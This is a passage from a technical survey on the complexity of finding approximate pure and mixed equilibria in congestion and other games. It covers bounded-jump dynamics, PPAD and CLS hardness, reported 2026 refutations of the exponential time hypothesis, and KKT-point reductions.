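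When the search stops at a solution S, no neighbour S′ has a lower rounded cost. Rounding adds at most nq to the cost of any solution, so S costs at most nq more than S′. The true cost c(S) is still above K/2, so nq is less than c(S) · ε/(1 + ε). Hence c(S′) is more than c(S)/(1 + ε), and S is an ε-local optimum.

Could a better algorithm replace 1/ε with log(1/ε)? As with knapsack, a small enough ε forces an exact solution. If all costs are whole numbers, no solution costs more than C, and ε is just below 1/C, then the cost of an ε-local optimum exceeds that of any neighbour by less than 1, so it is an exact local optimum. Unlike the argument for linear programming, this one needs no rounding step.

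This ε takes only about log₂ C digits to write down, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε) would find exact local optima in polynomial time. Conversely, an exact local optimum is an ε-local optimum for every ε. A general logarithmic bound for a PLS-complete problem is therefore exactly as unlikely as polynomial-time algorithms for all of PLS. With the same ε, the bound of Orlin and colleagues is about n · C · log₂ C steps, which is pseudo-polynomial.

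Their algorithm does not solve the problem of approximate equilibria, as Chien and Sinclair point out in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*. Suppose a lorry has only one possible route, with a delay of 999, while a cyclist has a delay of 2 and could switch to a path with a delay of 1. The switch would lower the potential by about 0.1 percent, from 1,001 to 1,000. The profile is therefore a local optimum to within one percent, even though the cyclist could halve their delay. The players would also have to know the potential of the whole game to decide whether a move lowered it enough.

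### Symmetric games with bounded jumps

Chien and Sinclair, whose paper first appeared in 2007, measure each player's gain against that player's own cost. In their ε-equilibrium, no player can reduce their cost by more than a fraction ε. This is the relative definition from the introduction, applied to costs instead of payoffs. Their dynamics allows only "ε-moves", which reduce the mover's cost by more than that fraction. If several players have such a move, the one with the largest relative gain moves first.

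The theorem has two conditions. The game must be symmetric, meaning that all players have the same strategies, and one additional user must not increase the delay on any resource by more than a factor of α:

d(t + 1) ≤ α · d(t) for every t ≥ 1.

Chien and Sinclair call this the bounded-jump condition. Delays that grow linearly from a nonnegative starting value satisfy it with α = 2, as does the exponential delay 2ᵗ. The condition rules out a resource that has zero delay with one user and positive delay with two.

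With n players whose costs never exceed C, the dynamics reaches an ε-equilibrium from any starting profile in at most about

(nα/ε) · ln(nC)

moves. For a hundred players, α = 2, C = 2⁴⁰ and an ε of one percent, this is about 650,000 moves. Doubling the number of digits in C raises the bound to about 1.2 million.

The proof must show that players with tiny costs do not make most of the moves. When player i is about to move to a new strategy, any other player j could choose that strategy instead, because the game is symmetric. Player j's cost would then be at most α times the cost i would have after moving, since each resource would have at most one more user than after i's move. If j's current cost were more than α times i's, j would have the larger relative gain and would move instead of i. So the player who moves always has a cost of at least 1/α times the highest cost in the game.

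The potential is at most the sum of all the players' costs, so the highest player cost is at least 1/n of the potential. The mover's cost is then at least 1/(αn) of the potential, so an ε-move reduces the potential by at least a fraction ε/(αn). The theorem follows from the relative bound at the start of the section.

Symmetry matters because without it one player's cost may have no bearing on whether another moves, as when the lorry cannot use the cyclist's path. The bounded-jump condition is also needed because any congestion game can be made symmetric by giving each original player a special resource with an enormous delay for a second user. Without a limit on jumps, a theorem about symmetric games would therefore cover all congestion games. Chien and Sinclair can allow a fixed number of resources to break the condition, but not one per player.

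The order of moves matters much less. The same bound holds if the player with the largest absolute gain moves, or the one with the highest cost among those with an ε-move. Even an adversary can choose the order, as long as every player gets a turn within each interval of T steps. The bound then becomes about

T · n(α + 1)/(ε(1 − ε)) · ln(nC).

Players can also have different tolerances. In the original dynamics, a player with tolerance ε moves at most a polynomial number of times, however small the other players' tolerances are, but may have to wait a long time to make those moves. Chien and Sinclair construct a game in which a more tolerant player has no reason to move until n players with zero tolerance have reached an equilibrium among themselves, which takes exponentially many steps.

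Exact equilibria remain hard to find under both conditions of the theorem. Chien and Sinclair prove that finding one is PLS-complete in symmetric games with α = 2, and that some starting profiles are exponentially many moves from any exact equilibrium. The second result rules out a logarithmic bound for their dynamics without any unproved assumption. With whole-number delays and an ε just below 1/C, every improving move is an ε-move, so the players stop only at an exact equilibrium. If the number of moves were at most a polynomial in n, α, log C and log(1/ε), they would reach one in polynomially many moves, which is impossible from those starting profiles.

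Chien and Sinclair construct these games by adding constants to the delays of a game with unbounded jumps. The constants leave the exact equilibria unchanged because they add the same amount to both of a player's strategies. But they raise every player's cost, so the same absolute gain becomes a smaller relative gain. Chien and Sinclair warn that an approximate equilibrium of the modified game may have little to do with those of the original.

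### Total cost in asymmetric games

The theorem does not extend to asymmetric games, in which players have different options. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, constructed such games with bounded jumps in which, from some starting profiles, every sequence of approximate improvement moves to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long, whatever rule decides who moves next.

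Awerbuch and colleagues showed in 2008 that the same kind of moves can still bring the players' total cost in these games close to a fixed multiple of the lowest possible total, OPT. For linear delays, if players make only ε-moves and all get regular turns, the total cost comes arbitrarily close to 2.5 · OPT in polynomially many steps. The factor 2.5 is the price of anarchy, the ratio between the total cost of the worst equilibrium and OPT.

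Their proof adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone. If this sum is Δ, then with linear delays

total cost ≤ 2.5 · OPT + 2Δ.

In the simplest version, the player with the largest absolute gain among those who have an ε-move moves. If these players could together gain more than a fraction δ of the total cost, one of them gains at least δ/n of it. Since the potential is at most the total cost, that move lowers the potential by at least a fraction δ/n, which can happen at most about (n/δ) · ln(Φ₀/Φ*) times. Once the possible gains from ε-moves add up to less than a fraction δ of the total cost, Δ is at most ε + δ times the total cost, because players without an ε-move can each save at most a fraction ε of their own cost. With ε and δ both at one percent, the inequality gives a total cost of at most 2.5/0.96, or about 2.6, times OPT.

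Here ε still limits which moves players may make, relative to their own costs, but the guarantee covers only the total cost, so the cyclist from the earlier example could still halve their delay. The total can also rise again after reaching the target, although the number of steps at which it is above the target has a polynomial bound.

The restriction to ε-moves is necessary. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a game with linear delays in which the total cost is still of order √n/log n times OPT after exponentially many exact best responses. One group of players simulates a binary counter that runs down from 2ⁿ − 1 to 0. Each of these players has an alternative resource that would cut their delay by a factor of about √n if nobody else used it. But about √n other players move from one of these resources to the next, so whenever a counter player gets a turn, the alternative is crowded and the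 player stays. Every move is a best response, and every player gets a turn in each step of the count.

In this construction, the crowding players move far more often than the counter players have turns. Fanelli, Flammini and Moscardelli (2012), in *The speed of convergence in congestion games under best-response dynamics*, exclude such schedules by requiring every player to make at least one best response, but no more than a constant number, in each interval of order n steps. If the delays are linear, exact best responses then bring the total cost within a constant factor of OPT after order n · log log n moves, and some games need that many. For a million players, log log n is about 4, so each player needs a few moves, up to a constant factor.

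### Games where approximation does not help

Skopalik and Vöcking also studied the problem of finding an approximate equilibrium by any method, not only by following the players' moves. They call a profile a ρ-approximate equilibrium, for ρ > 1, if no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of ρ by switching strategies. Chien and Sinclair's ε corresponds to ρ = 1/(1 − ε), so ε = 0.01 gives a ρ of about 1.01 and ε = 0.5 gives ρ = 2.

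If the delays are unrestricted, finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable ρ. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium* (2011) states the same result for every such ε between 0 and 1. The problem is PLS-complete even at an ε of 0.999, where players ignore any move that does not cut their cost to less than a thousandth of its current value. The reduction starts from FLIP, the circuit problem from the previous section, and makes the gaps between costs so large that even a rough approximate equilibrium gives a local optimum of the circuit.

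This result is much stronger than the argument against a logarithmic bound. That argument applies only when ε is so small that any approximate solution must be exact, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows like 1/ε. In congestion games with unrestricted delays, a polynomial-time algorithm even for ε fixed at one half would make every problem in PLS solvable in polynomial time.

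The result is compatible with the algorithm of Orlin and colleagues because that algorithm limits improvements relative to the potential rather than to each player's cost. It finds a profile at which no single move lowers the potential by more than a small fraction, but players with small costs may still be able to cut those costs by any factor.

### Constant-factor equilibria

Polynomial delays with nonnegative coefficients and fixed degree d cannot produce such large gaps, because one more user raises the delay by at most a factor of 2ᵈ. In *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria in asymmetric games with these delays. If the delays are linear, the algorithm finds a state where no player can reduce their total delay by more than a factor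 of 2 + ε by changing only their own strategy. For degree d ≥ 2, the factor is d^O(d), which is constant for fixed d but grows quickly as d increases.

The algorithm starts by giving each player the strategy that would cost least if nobody else were playing. It then sorts the players into blocks by this cost. Each block covers a wide enough range that costs in different blocks differ by large polynomial factors, except near the boundaries. The algorithm then goes through the blocks from highest cost to lowest.

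In each phase, players in the current block make a best response only if it reduces their cost by a factor of more than p, which is slightly above 2 for linear delays. Players in the next block can do so whenever the factor exceeds q, which is only slightly above 1. When no such moves remain, the players in the current block never move again. The next block then becomes the current one, and its players' threshold rises from q to p.

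The change of threshold keeps later phases from undoing earlier ones. At the end of a phase, the players in the next block are close to an exact equilibrium among themselves. For linear delays, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the potential of such a profile is at most 2q/(2 − q) times the lowest possible potential, which is just above 2 when q is just above 1. If these players then made many moves while their costs were high, each dividing the mover's cost by more than p, their potential would fall below its lowest possible value. The players who move in the new phase must therefore have small costs compared with the finished players, so their moves cannot greatly raise a finished player's cost or greatly lower the cost of that player's other strategies.

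Within a phase, the movers' costs differ by at most a polynomial factor, so each move removes a substantial part of the relevant potential. If ε is an inverse power of n, the proof gives a bound of order n⁶/ε⁵ moves for linear delays. This inverse-ε bound does not depend on how many digits the delays have, because at most n blocks contain players and the algorithm skips the empty ones. It also does not depend on the number of resources or strategies, although these affect the time to compute a best response.

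Skopalik and Vöcking's exponentially long sequences start from profiles chosen to be bad. The algorithm avoids these sequences by choosing the starting profile and coordinating the players, so its bound does not apply to players who start from any profile and move in any order.

The ε in 2 + ε also has a different meaning from Chien and Sinclair's. As it goes to zero, players may still be able to halve their costs, so a tiny ε does not give an exact equilibrium. The argument against logarithmic bounds therefore does not rule out replacing the factor 1/ε⁵ with a power of log(1/ε).

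Caragiannis and colleagues also show that the coefficients must be nonnegative. If linear delays can have negative constants, finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is again PLS-complete for every ρ that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute, even if at most two players can use each resource. One such delay is w · (x − 1), used in the previous section to turn the cut game into a congestion game. It is zero for one user and w for two. When all players are on the same side in the triangle with weights 1, 2 and 4, player c has a cost of 2 + 4 = 6 and can reduce it to zero by switching sides. If we add w to each delay, making it w · x, the same move reduces c's cost from 12 to 6. Adding w doesn't change the exact equilibria, but with the new delays, no player in any cut game can reduce their cost by more than half, so every profile is a 2-approximate equilibrium.

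Caragiannis and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find (1 + ε)-approximate equilibria when the delays are linear with nonnegative coefficients and ε is an inverse polynomial in n. They believed that no such algorithm exists and that their factor of 2 is close to the best possible. They also left open how the best possible factor relates to the ratio between the potential of an almost exact equilibrium and the lowest potential. This ratio determines their algorithm's guarantee, and they found games with linear delays in which the ratio reaches 2.

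## Mixed equilibria and the classes PPAD and CLS, 2006 to 2026

Best-response dynamics reach a pure equilibrium in a congestion game because each improving move lowers Rosenthal's potential. A general game may have neither a potential nor a pure equilibrium, so the task is to find a mixed equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem. In two-player games, finding one to within ε is PPAD-hard even when ε is only polynomially small, so an inverse-ε bound is as unlikely as a logarithmic one. Mixed equilibria of potential games are easier to approximate and have inverse-ε bounds, but a logarithmic bound would make every problem in CLS solvable in polynomial time.

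### Following a line to its end

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in the early 1990s. Its defining problem is End-of-Line. The input describes a directed graph in which every vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of lines, loops and isolated vertices. Given a vertex with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find any other end of a line.

Suppose eight vertices have arrows 1→4→6→8 and 7→2→3, and vertex 5 is isolated. The given start is vertex 1, and the solutions are 8, 7 and 3. A solution always exists because every line has two ends.

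The task would be easy if the input listed all the vertices. Instead, it consists of two circuits, S for the successor of a vertex and P for its predecessor. If vertices are strings of m bits and the given start is the string of zeros, a solution is a string x for which

P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0.

The first condition means that no arrow leaves x, and the second that no arrow enters it. With m = 100 there are about 10³⁰ vertices, and following the line from the start can take almost that many steps. As with PLS, the task is to find any solution, not necessarily the one at the end of this line. PPAD contains the problems that always have a solution, let a proposed solution be checked quickly, and reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time.

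Fixed points connect equilibria to such lines. One of Nash's proofs uses a continuous map that shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies that would earn more. Its fixed points, the profiles it leaves unchanged, are exactly the equilibria, and a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that one exists. In 1928, Emanuel Sperner found a discrete version of Brouwer's theorem. For a map on a triangle, one cuts the triangle into many small ones and colours each corner red, green or blue according to the direction in which the map moves it. An edge with one red end and one green end acts as a door. A small triangle has one door if its corners have all three colours, and otherwise either two or none. A walk that enters through a door on the outer boundary can therefore end only in a three-coloured triangle or back outside. The number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk ends inside.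 The map moves the corners of that triangle in three different directions, so if the triangle is small enough, the map hardly moves it.

In the 1960s, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson gave an algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player game by following a similar path. The algorithm can take exponentially many steps.

### Hardness in two-player games

In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium with four or more players is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Some games with three or more players have only irrational equilibria, so their theorem concerns approximate equilibria with exponentially small errors. Two groups soon extended it to three players. Many researchers still hoped for a polynomial-time algorithm for two players, because two-player games with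 rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium.

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, report that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete too. They prove that it remains PPAD-complete even if an error of n^(−c) is allowed, where n is the number of strategies and c is any positive constant.

Earlier proofs needed exponentially small errors because they placed the lines of End-of-Line on a grid with few dimensions. A three-dimensional grid with 2³⁰⁰ points has 2¹⁰⁰ positions along each side, so a mixed strategy must encode each coordinate to a hundred binary digits. Chen and colleagues instead use many dimensions and a constant side length. With a hundred dimensions, eight positions per side are enough for 2³⁰⁰ points, so each coordinate needs only three binary digits. The players' probabilities represent these coordinates,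 and the equilibrium conditions implement the logic and arithmetic of the circuits.

This result is much stronger than the argument against a logarithmic bound for knapsack or congestion games, because it holds for ε = 1/n, while that argument needs an exponentially small ε. If some dynamics reached an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/ε, and each step took polynomial time, setting ε = 1/n would give a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. Chen, Teng and Paul Valiant proved the same hardness for payoffs of 0 and 1, so it does not depend on large numbers in the payoff table. Unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms, this problem therefore has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

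### Constant errors

For a fixed ε, such as one percent, an algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time between polynomial and exponential. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that some ε-equilibrium uses few strategies. They drew k strategies at random from each player's mixture in an exact equilibrium and had each player choose among their k draws with equal probability. Each strategy earns about as much against the opponent's draws as against the original mixture. The chance that a particular strategy's payoff is off by more than a small multiple of ε shrinks exponentially in kε². Only 2n strategies need accurate payoffs, so a k of order (log n)/ε² is enough.

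The algorithm tries all mixtures of this kind, which takes time n^(O((log n)/ε²)). For constant ε this is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows only like a power of log n. If n is 2²⁰, then n^(log₂ n) is 2⁴⁰⁰, much more than a typical polynomial but far less than 2ⁿ. The algorithm is faster than checking all sets of strategies only in large games. With a thousand strategies and an ε of one tenth, (ln n)/ε² is about 690, so the bound on k barely restricts the search.

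Polynomial time is enough for larger errors. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two best responses give a ½-equilibrium. Pick any row i, let j be the column player's best response to it, and let k be the row player's best response to j. The row player plays i and k with probability ½ each, and the column player plays j. Each player then plays optimally at least half of the time, so neither can gain more than ½ by deviating.

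Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that better algorithms have reduced this error to 0.3393, then to one third in 2023 and about 0.3095 in 2026. The best known error guarantee is one half for three players and approaches the trivial value of 1 as the number of players grows.

There is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε, two-player games with n strategies require time

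n^((log n)^(1−o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero. This matches the algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta almost exactly, but it depends on a hypothesis called ETH for PPAD. The hypothesis is that End-of-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n) for circuits with a description of length n. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of a power of log n.

The proof converts an End-of-Line instance of length n into a game with about N = 2^√n strategies per player, so n is about (log N)² and 2ⁿ is about N^(log N). Because the game is exponentially larger than the instance, the proof does not establish PPAD-completeness. PPAD-completeness is unlikely to hold for a constant ε, because the quasi-polynomial algorithm would then solve End-of-Line much faster than the hypothesis allows.

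Deng and colleagues extend the hardness to every constant ε below 1, in games with enough players. They turn a game G into a larger game in which the average payoff is tiny whatever the players do. A fixed calculation extracts an approximate equilibrium of G from any ε-equilibrium of the larger game. If the calculation fails on a profile, every player has a deviation with payoff almost 1, so some player can gain more than ε and the profile is not an ε-equilibrium. For ε = 0.99, the hard games must have more than a hundred players, because a known polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of 1 − 1/p with p players.

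For errors between constant and inverse-polynomial, Golowich (2026) shows in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that the factor 1/ε² in the exponent of the 2003 algorithm is essentially the best possible, provided that ε goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n. The proof assumes two conjectures, ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD. OpenAI proved PCP for PPAD in a 2026 preprint that Deng and colleagues cite, using a reduction that increases the size of the instance only slightly, so ETH for PPAD should now be the only unproved assumption.

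The threshold can be sharp in more structured games. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on how many others choose each strategy. With n players and three strategies, for every constant a below 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with error n^(−a). For an error of 1/n, *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives a quasi-polynomial lower bound on the running time, assuming ETH for PPAD.

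### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

ETH for PPAD is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables in each clause has a satisfying assignment.

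ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor, 2 to a power of order

n · log log n / √(log n),

as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. A day later came Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies formalised their results in Lean.

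The PPAD-completeness theorems do not use ETH, so they are unaffected. Rubinstein's lower bound also still holds. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithm reduces the exponent only by a factor smaller than a power of log n, and that ETH for PPAD already allows such savings.

A stricter version of ETH for PPAD, in which End-of-Line on circuits with g gates requires 2^(cg) time for some constant c > 0, would now be false. A 3-SAT formula can express that x is the end of a line, using roughly one variable for each gate of the two circuits. The new algorithm counts satisfying assignments, so fixing the variables one at a time while keeping the count above zero gives a solution in 2^o(g) time.

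The same translation shows that a 3-SAT algorithm running in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute ETH for PPAD. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose relying on an older hypothesis from 1990, which they prove equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any c < 1. Many lower bounds for NP-hard problems survive under that hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. ETH for PPAD implies the hypothesis, but the hypothesis does not imply ETH for PPAD.

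Rubinstein's reduction would still give a superpolynomial lower bound even if End-of-Line could be solved much faster than the bound assumes. If the fastest End-of-Line algorithm took 2^(n^0.9) time, for example, the lower bound would be about N^((log N)^0.8). A polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε would require End-of-Line to be solvable in about 2^√n time.

Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), raise the question of whether ETH for PPAD is plausible even if one accepts ETH. Rubinstein accepted ETH for PPAD for two reasons. The first, that researchers widely used the corresponding hypothesis for NP, is now much weaker. The second was a proof that any algorithm that treats the circuits as black boxes, using only their outputs, needs exponentially many queries. The proof still holds, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because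 an algorithm may also inspect the circuits.

The refutation has no practical effect on computing equilibria. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

### Gradient descent and its step bound

Finding a mixed equilibrium is in PPAD. For potential games it is also in PLS, because finding a pure equilibrium is in PLS and every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. Complexity theorists believe that neither class contains the other, and if so, a problem in both cannot be complete for either.

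Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced CLS, short for "continuous local search", in 2011 for problems of this kind. An instance consists of a continuous map f from a cube to itself, a continuous potential p on the cube, and an error ε. The task is to find a point x at which applying the map lowers the potential by at most ε:

p(f(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε.

The input also includes a limit on how steeply both functions can change, and a pair of points that violates this limit counts as a solution too. Finding an approximate fixed point of f would be in PPAD without the potential, and would be ordinary local search without continuity.

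Gradient descent is the most familiar example. To minimise a smooth function p, it repeatedly moves a short distance in the direction of steepest descent. On a bounded region, it moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step would leave the region. The process can stop at a point that is not even a local minimum, such as a flat point on a saddle. What it finds is a KKT point, named after William Karush, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. For a box with coordinates between 0 and 1, let Fᵢ be the slope of p in coordinate i. A point z is a KKT point if, for every i,

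- Fᵢ(z) ≤ 0 whenever zᵢ > 0, and
- Fᵢ(z) ≥ 0 whenever zᵢ < 1.

So the slope in a coordinate is zero unless that coordinate is at its limit and moving it in the improving direction would leave the box. An ε-KKT point satisfies the same conditions with ε and −ε in place of the zeros.

The number of steps has a short derivation. Suppose that the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the function's values span a range of V. At a point where the steepest slope is s, walk straight downhill. The slope in that direction starts at −s and rises at a rate of at most L, so the function keeps falling for a distance of at least s/L. The total fall is at least the area of a triangle with height s and base s/L, which is

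s²/(2L).

As long as s exceeds ε, each step of length s/L lowers the function by more than ε²/(2L). The total fall cannot exceed V, so there are fewer than

2LV/ε²

such steps. At the boundary of the region, the same bound holds if the length of the actual move, multiplied by L, replaces s.

With L = V = 1, gradient descent needs at most 20,000 steps to reach an error of one percent, but the bound for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is 2⁸¹ steps, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. This inverse-ε bound does not depend directly on the number of dimensions, so gradient descent takes polynomial time even with thousands of variables if L, V and 1/ε are at most polynomial in the input size. Hard instances must therefore have a parameter that is exponentially large or small, such as an ε of 2⁻ⁿ written in binary. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) calls its use of such parameters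 "a necessary evil".

The table compares the effect of ε on three problems, with payoffs, L and V at a fixed scale.

| Problem | Constant ε | ε = 1/n | Exponentially small ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Equilibrium of a general two-player game | quasi-polynomial time | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| KKT point of a smooth function | polynomial time | polynomial time | CLS-complete |

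In one dimension, bisection finds an approximate KKT point in a logarithmic number of steps, even for functions with many hills and valleys. If the function rises at the left end of the interval or falls at the right end, that end is a KKT point. Otherwise, the slope is negative at the left end and positive at the right, and each halving keeps an interval with this property. After about log₂(L/ε) halvings, the slope is within ε of zero throughout the interval. In two dimensions, a negative slope at one point and a positive slope at another no longer guarantee a KKT point between them.

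### CLS equals the intersection of PPAD and PLS

Every CLS problem is in both PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2020 that the converse also holds, so CLS equals the intersection of PPAD and PLS. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had conjectured otherwise, and most researchers had agreed with them. The proof shows that finding a KKT point of a smooth function on a square is complete for the intersection. Gradient descent solves this problem and is a form of continuous local search, so CLS contains the whole intersection.

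One direction of the proof uses two stopping rules for gradient descent. If it stops when the next step would lower the function by at most ε, finding a stopping point is a local search problem in PLS. If it stops when the next step would move the point by at most ε, finding a stopping point means finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map, a problem in PPAD. Fearnley and colleagues show that both versions are equivalent to finding an ε-KKT point.

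The other direction requires a problem to which everything in the intersection reduces. An artificial one is easy to construct. The input is an End-of-Line instance and an instance of a PLS-complete problem, and the task is to solve either of them. Any problem in both PPAD and PLS reduces to each of the two, and a solution to either instance translates back into a solution of the original problem.

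For the PLS half, Fearnley and colleagues use a problem called Iter. Its input is a circuit C that maps each whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ to itself or to a larger number in that range, and maps 1 to a larger number. The task is to find a number v such that C(v) > v and C(C(v)) = C(v). Such a number exists because applying C repeatedly, starting from 1, can increase the number only finitely many times.

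Their reduction turns the two instances into one smooth function on the square. It draws the lines of the End-of-Line instance as narrow paths and arranges the slopes so that an end of a line creates a KKT point. Heights must fall steadily along a downhill path, but the circuits do not give a vertex's distance along its line, so the height of a path can depend only on its position in the square. Where a line doubles back, a falling stretch meets a rising one, which can create a KKT point that is not an end of any line.

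No construction of this kind can avoid all such false solutions unless PPAD is contained in PLS, because finding a KKT point is a PLS problem. Fearnley and colleagues instead make false solutions hard to find by inserting a small labyrinth, built from the Iter instance, wherever one would appear. Finding a KKT point inside a labyrinth means solving Iter, so every KKT point on the square gives a solution to at least one of the two problems.

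### Evidence that CLS is hard

Given any instance from PPAD and any instance from PLS, a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS would solve at least one of the two, though it would not necessarily solve every problem in either class. An algorithm that could always do this would be surprising if both classes are hard.

There is also evidence from cryptography that CLS contains hard problems. Pavel Hubáček and Eylon Yogev proved that it does if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and standard assumptions hold. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was scrambled. Hubáček and Yogev also proved an exponential lower bound for algorithms that can only query the functions at chosen points.

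As with PLS, NP-hardness is not a realistic goal, and an unconditional proof that CLS has no polynomial-time algorithm would imply P ≠ NP.

These results concern the problem of finding any KKT point, not just the behaviour of gradient descent. A proof that gradient descent takes exponentially many steps would be weaker evidence that the problem is hard. The simplex method can also take exponentially many steps under common pivot rules, yet linear programming is solvable in polynomial time.

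### Mixed equilibria as KKT points

In a potential game where each player has two strategies, 0 and 1, let xᵢ be the probability that player i plays 1. The expected potential is then a polynomial in these probabilities, and its slope in xᵢ is player i's expected payoff from strategy 1 minus that from strategy 0. A KKT point of the problem of maximising the expected potential is therefore a mixed equilibrium, a profile in which every player uses only best responses. An ε-KKT point corresponds to a well-supported ε-equilibrium, where no strategy in use is more than ε worse than the best one.

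Mixed equilibria can be far easier to find than pure ones. In the cut game, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, but finding a mixed one requires no computation. If every player chooses a side by tossing a fair coin, each player expects half the weight of their links to be cut whichever side they choose, so nobody can gain by changing strategy.

Such a shortcut is unlikely to exist for all congestion games. In 2021, Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein used the theorem of Fearnley and colleagues to prove that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. Their construction needs groups of five players whose shared payoff depends on all five choices, so the potential contains products of five probabilities. It also uses arbitrary sets of resources, so it left open the case of drivers on a road network.

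The theorem of Fearnley and colleagues concerns functions given by circuits, which can be very complicated. In 2025, the same group proved that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete even for quadratic polynomials on a box. Their polynomials contain squares of variables. In a network coordination game, each pair of neighbours receives a common payoff that depends on their two choices, and the potential contains products of two different probabilities but no squares.

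Ioannis Anagnostides, Ioannis Panageas and Jingming Yan closed both gaps in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, published in September 2026. They proved CLS-completeness for mixed equilibria of network coordination games, even with two strategies per player, and for KKT points of bilinear polynomials, which are quadratics without squared terms. They extended the result to network congestion games with linear delays by adapting the construction that Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking used for pure equilibria.

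Similar results hold for some two-player games. When both players always receive the same payoff, finding a pure equilibrium is trivial, because the highest entry in the payoff table is one. But Abheek Ghosh and Alexandros Hollender proved in 2024 that when such a game is symmetric, finding an equilibrium where both players use the same mixed strategy is CLS-complete.

### Decoding a solution in two ways

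Why are squares so important? Consider minimising

p(z) = z² − z

for z between 0 and 1. The slope is 2z − 1, so the only KKT point is z = 1/2. A natural way to remove the square is to use two copies of the variable, x and y, and minimise

P(x, y) = 2xy − x − y,

which equals 2p(z) when x = y = z. This polynomial has a KKT point at x = y = 1/2, as intended. But it has another at x = 0 and y = 1, where the slope is 1 in x and −1 in y. The copies disagree there, and neither is a KKT point of p.

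A bilinear polynomial always has such corner solutions. It is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so we can move the variables one at a time to 0 or 1 without raising the value. Some corner is therefore a global minimum and a KKT point. A quadratic may have no KKT point at any corner, so a reduction from quadratics to bilinear polynomials must also map the bilinear polynomial's corner solutions to KKT points of the quadratic.

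Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan handle this with two ways of decoding a solution. The first is to read the KKT point directly from the copies when they agree. The second uses a discrete search for the same KKT point. Divide each side of the box into steps of length δ, and allow a move of one step in one coordinate. Suppose that the coefficients of the squares in p are at most one half in absolute value, which rescaling can ensure. Moving one step up in coordinate i then changes p by at most

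δFᵢ + δ²/2.

If no move lowers p, Fᵢ is at least −δ/2 wherever a step up is possible and at most δ/2 wherever a step down is possible, so the grid point is a δ/2-KKT point. Even with exponentially small grid steps, each coordinate takes only polynomially many bits. This search is a PLS problem, and the reduction that Yannakakis and Schaffer used for the cut game turns it into a bilinear polynomial h over 0/1 variables. Every local minimum of h encodes an approximate KKT point of p.

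The final polynomial combines h with the copies. Each variable of h receives its own control variables and its own two copies of all the variables of p. Extra bilinear terms link the disagreement between the copies to the slopes of h, so that the KKT conditions leave two possibilities:

- If some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, its slope must be zero. The extra terms then force the corresponding copies to agree, and their common value is a KKT point of p.
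- If every control variable is 0 or 1, the controls form a local minimum of h, which also leads to a KKT point of p.

Both kinds of solution here solve the same problem, whereas the two kinds in the reduction of Fearnley and colleagues solve different problems.

### From an ε-KKT point to an exact one

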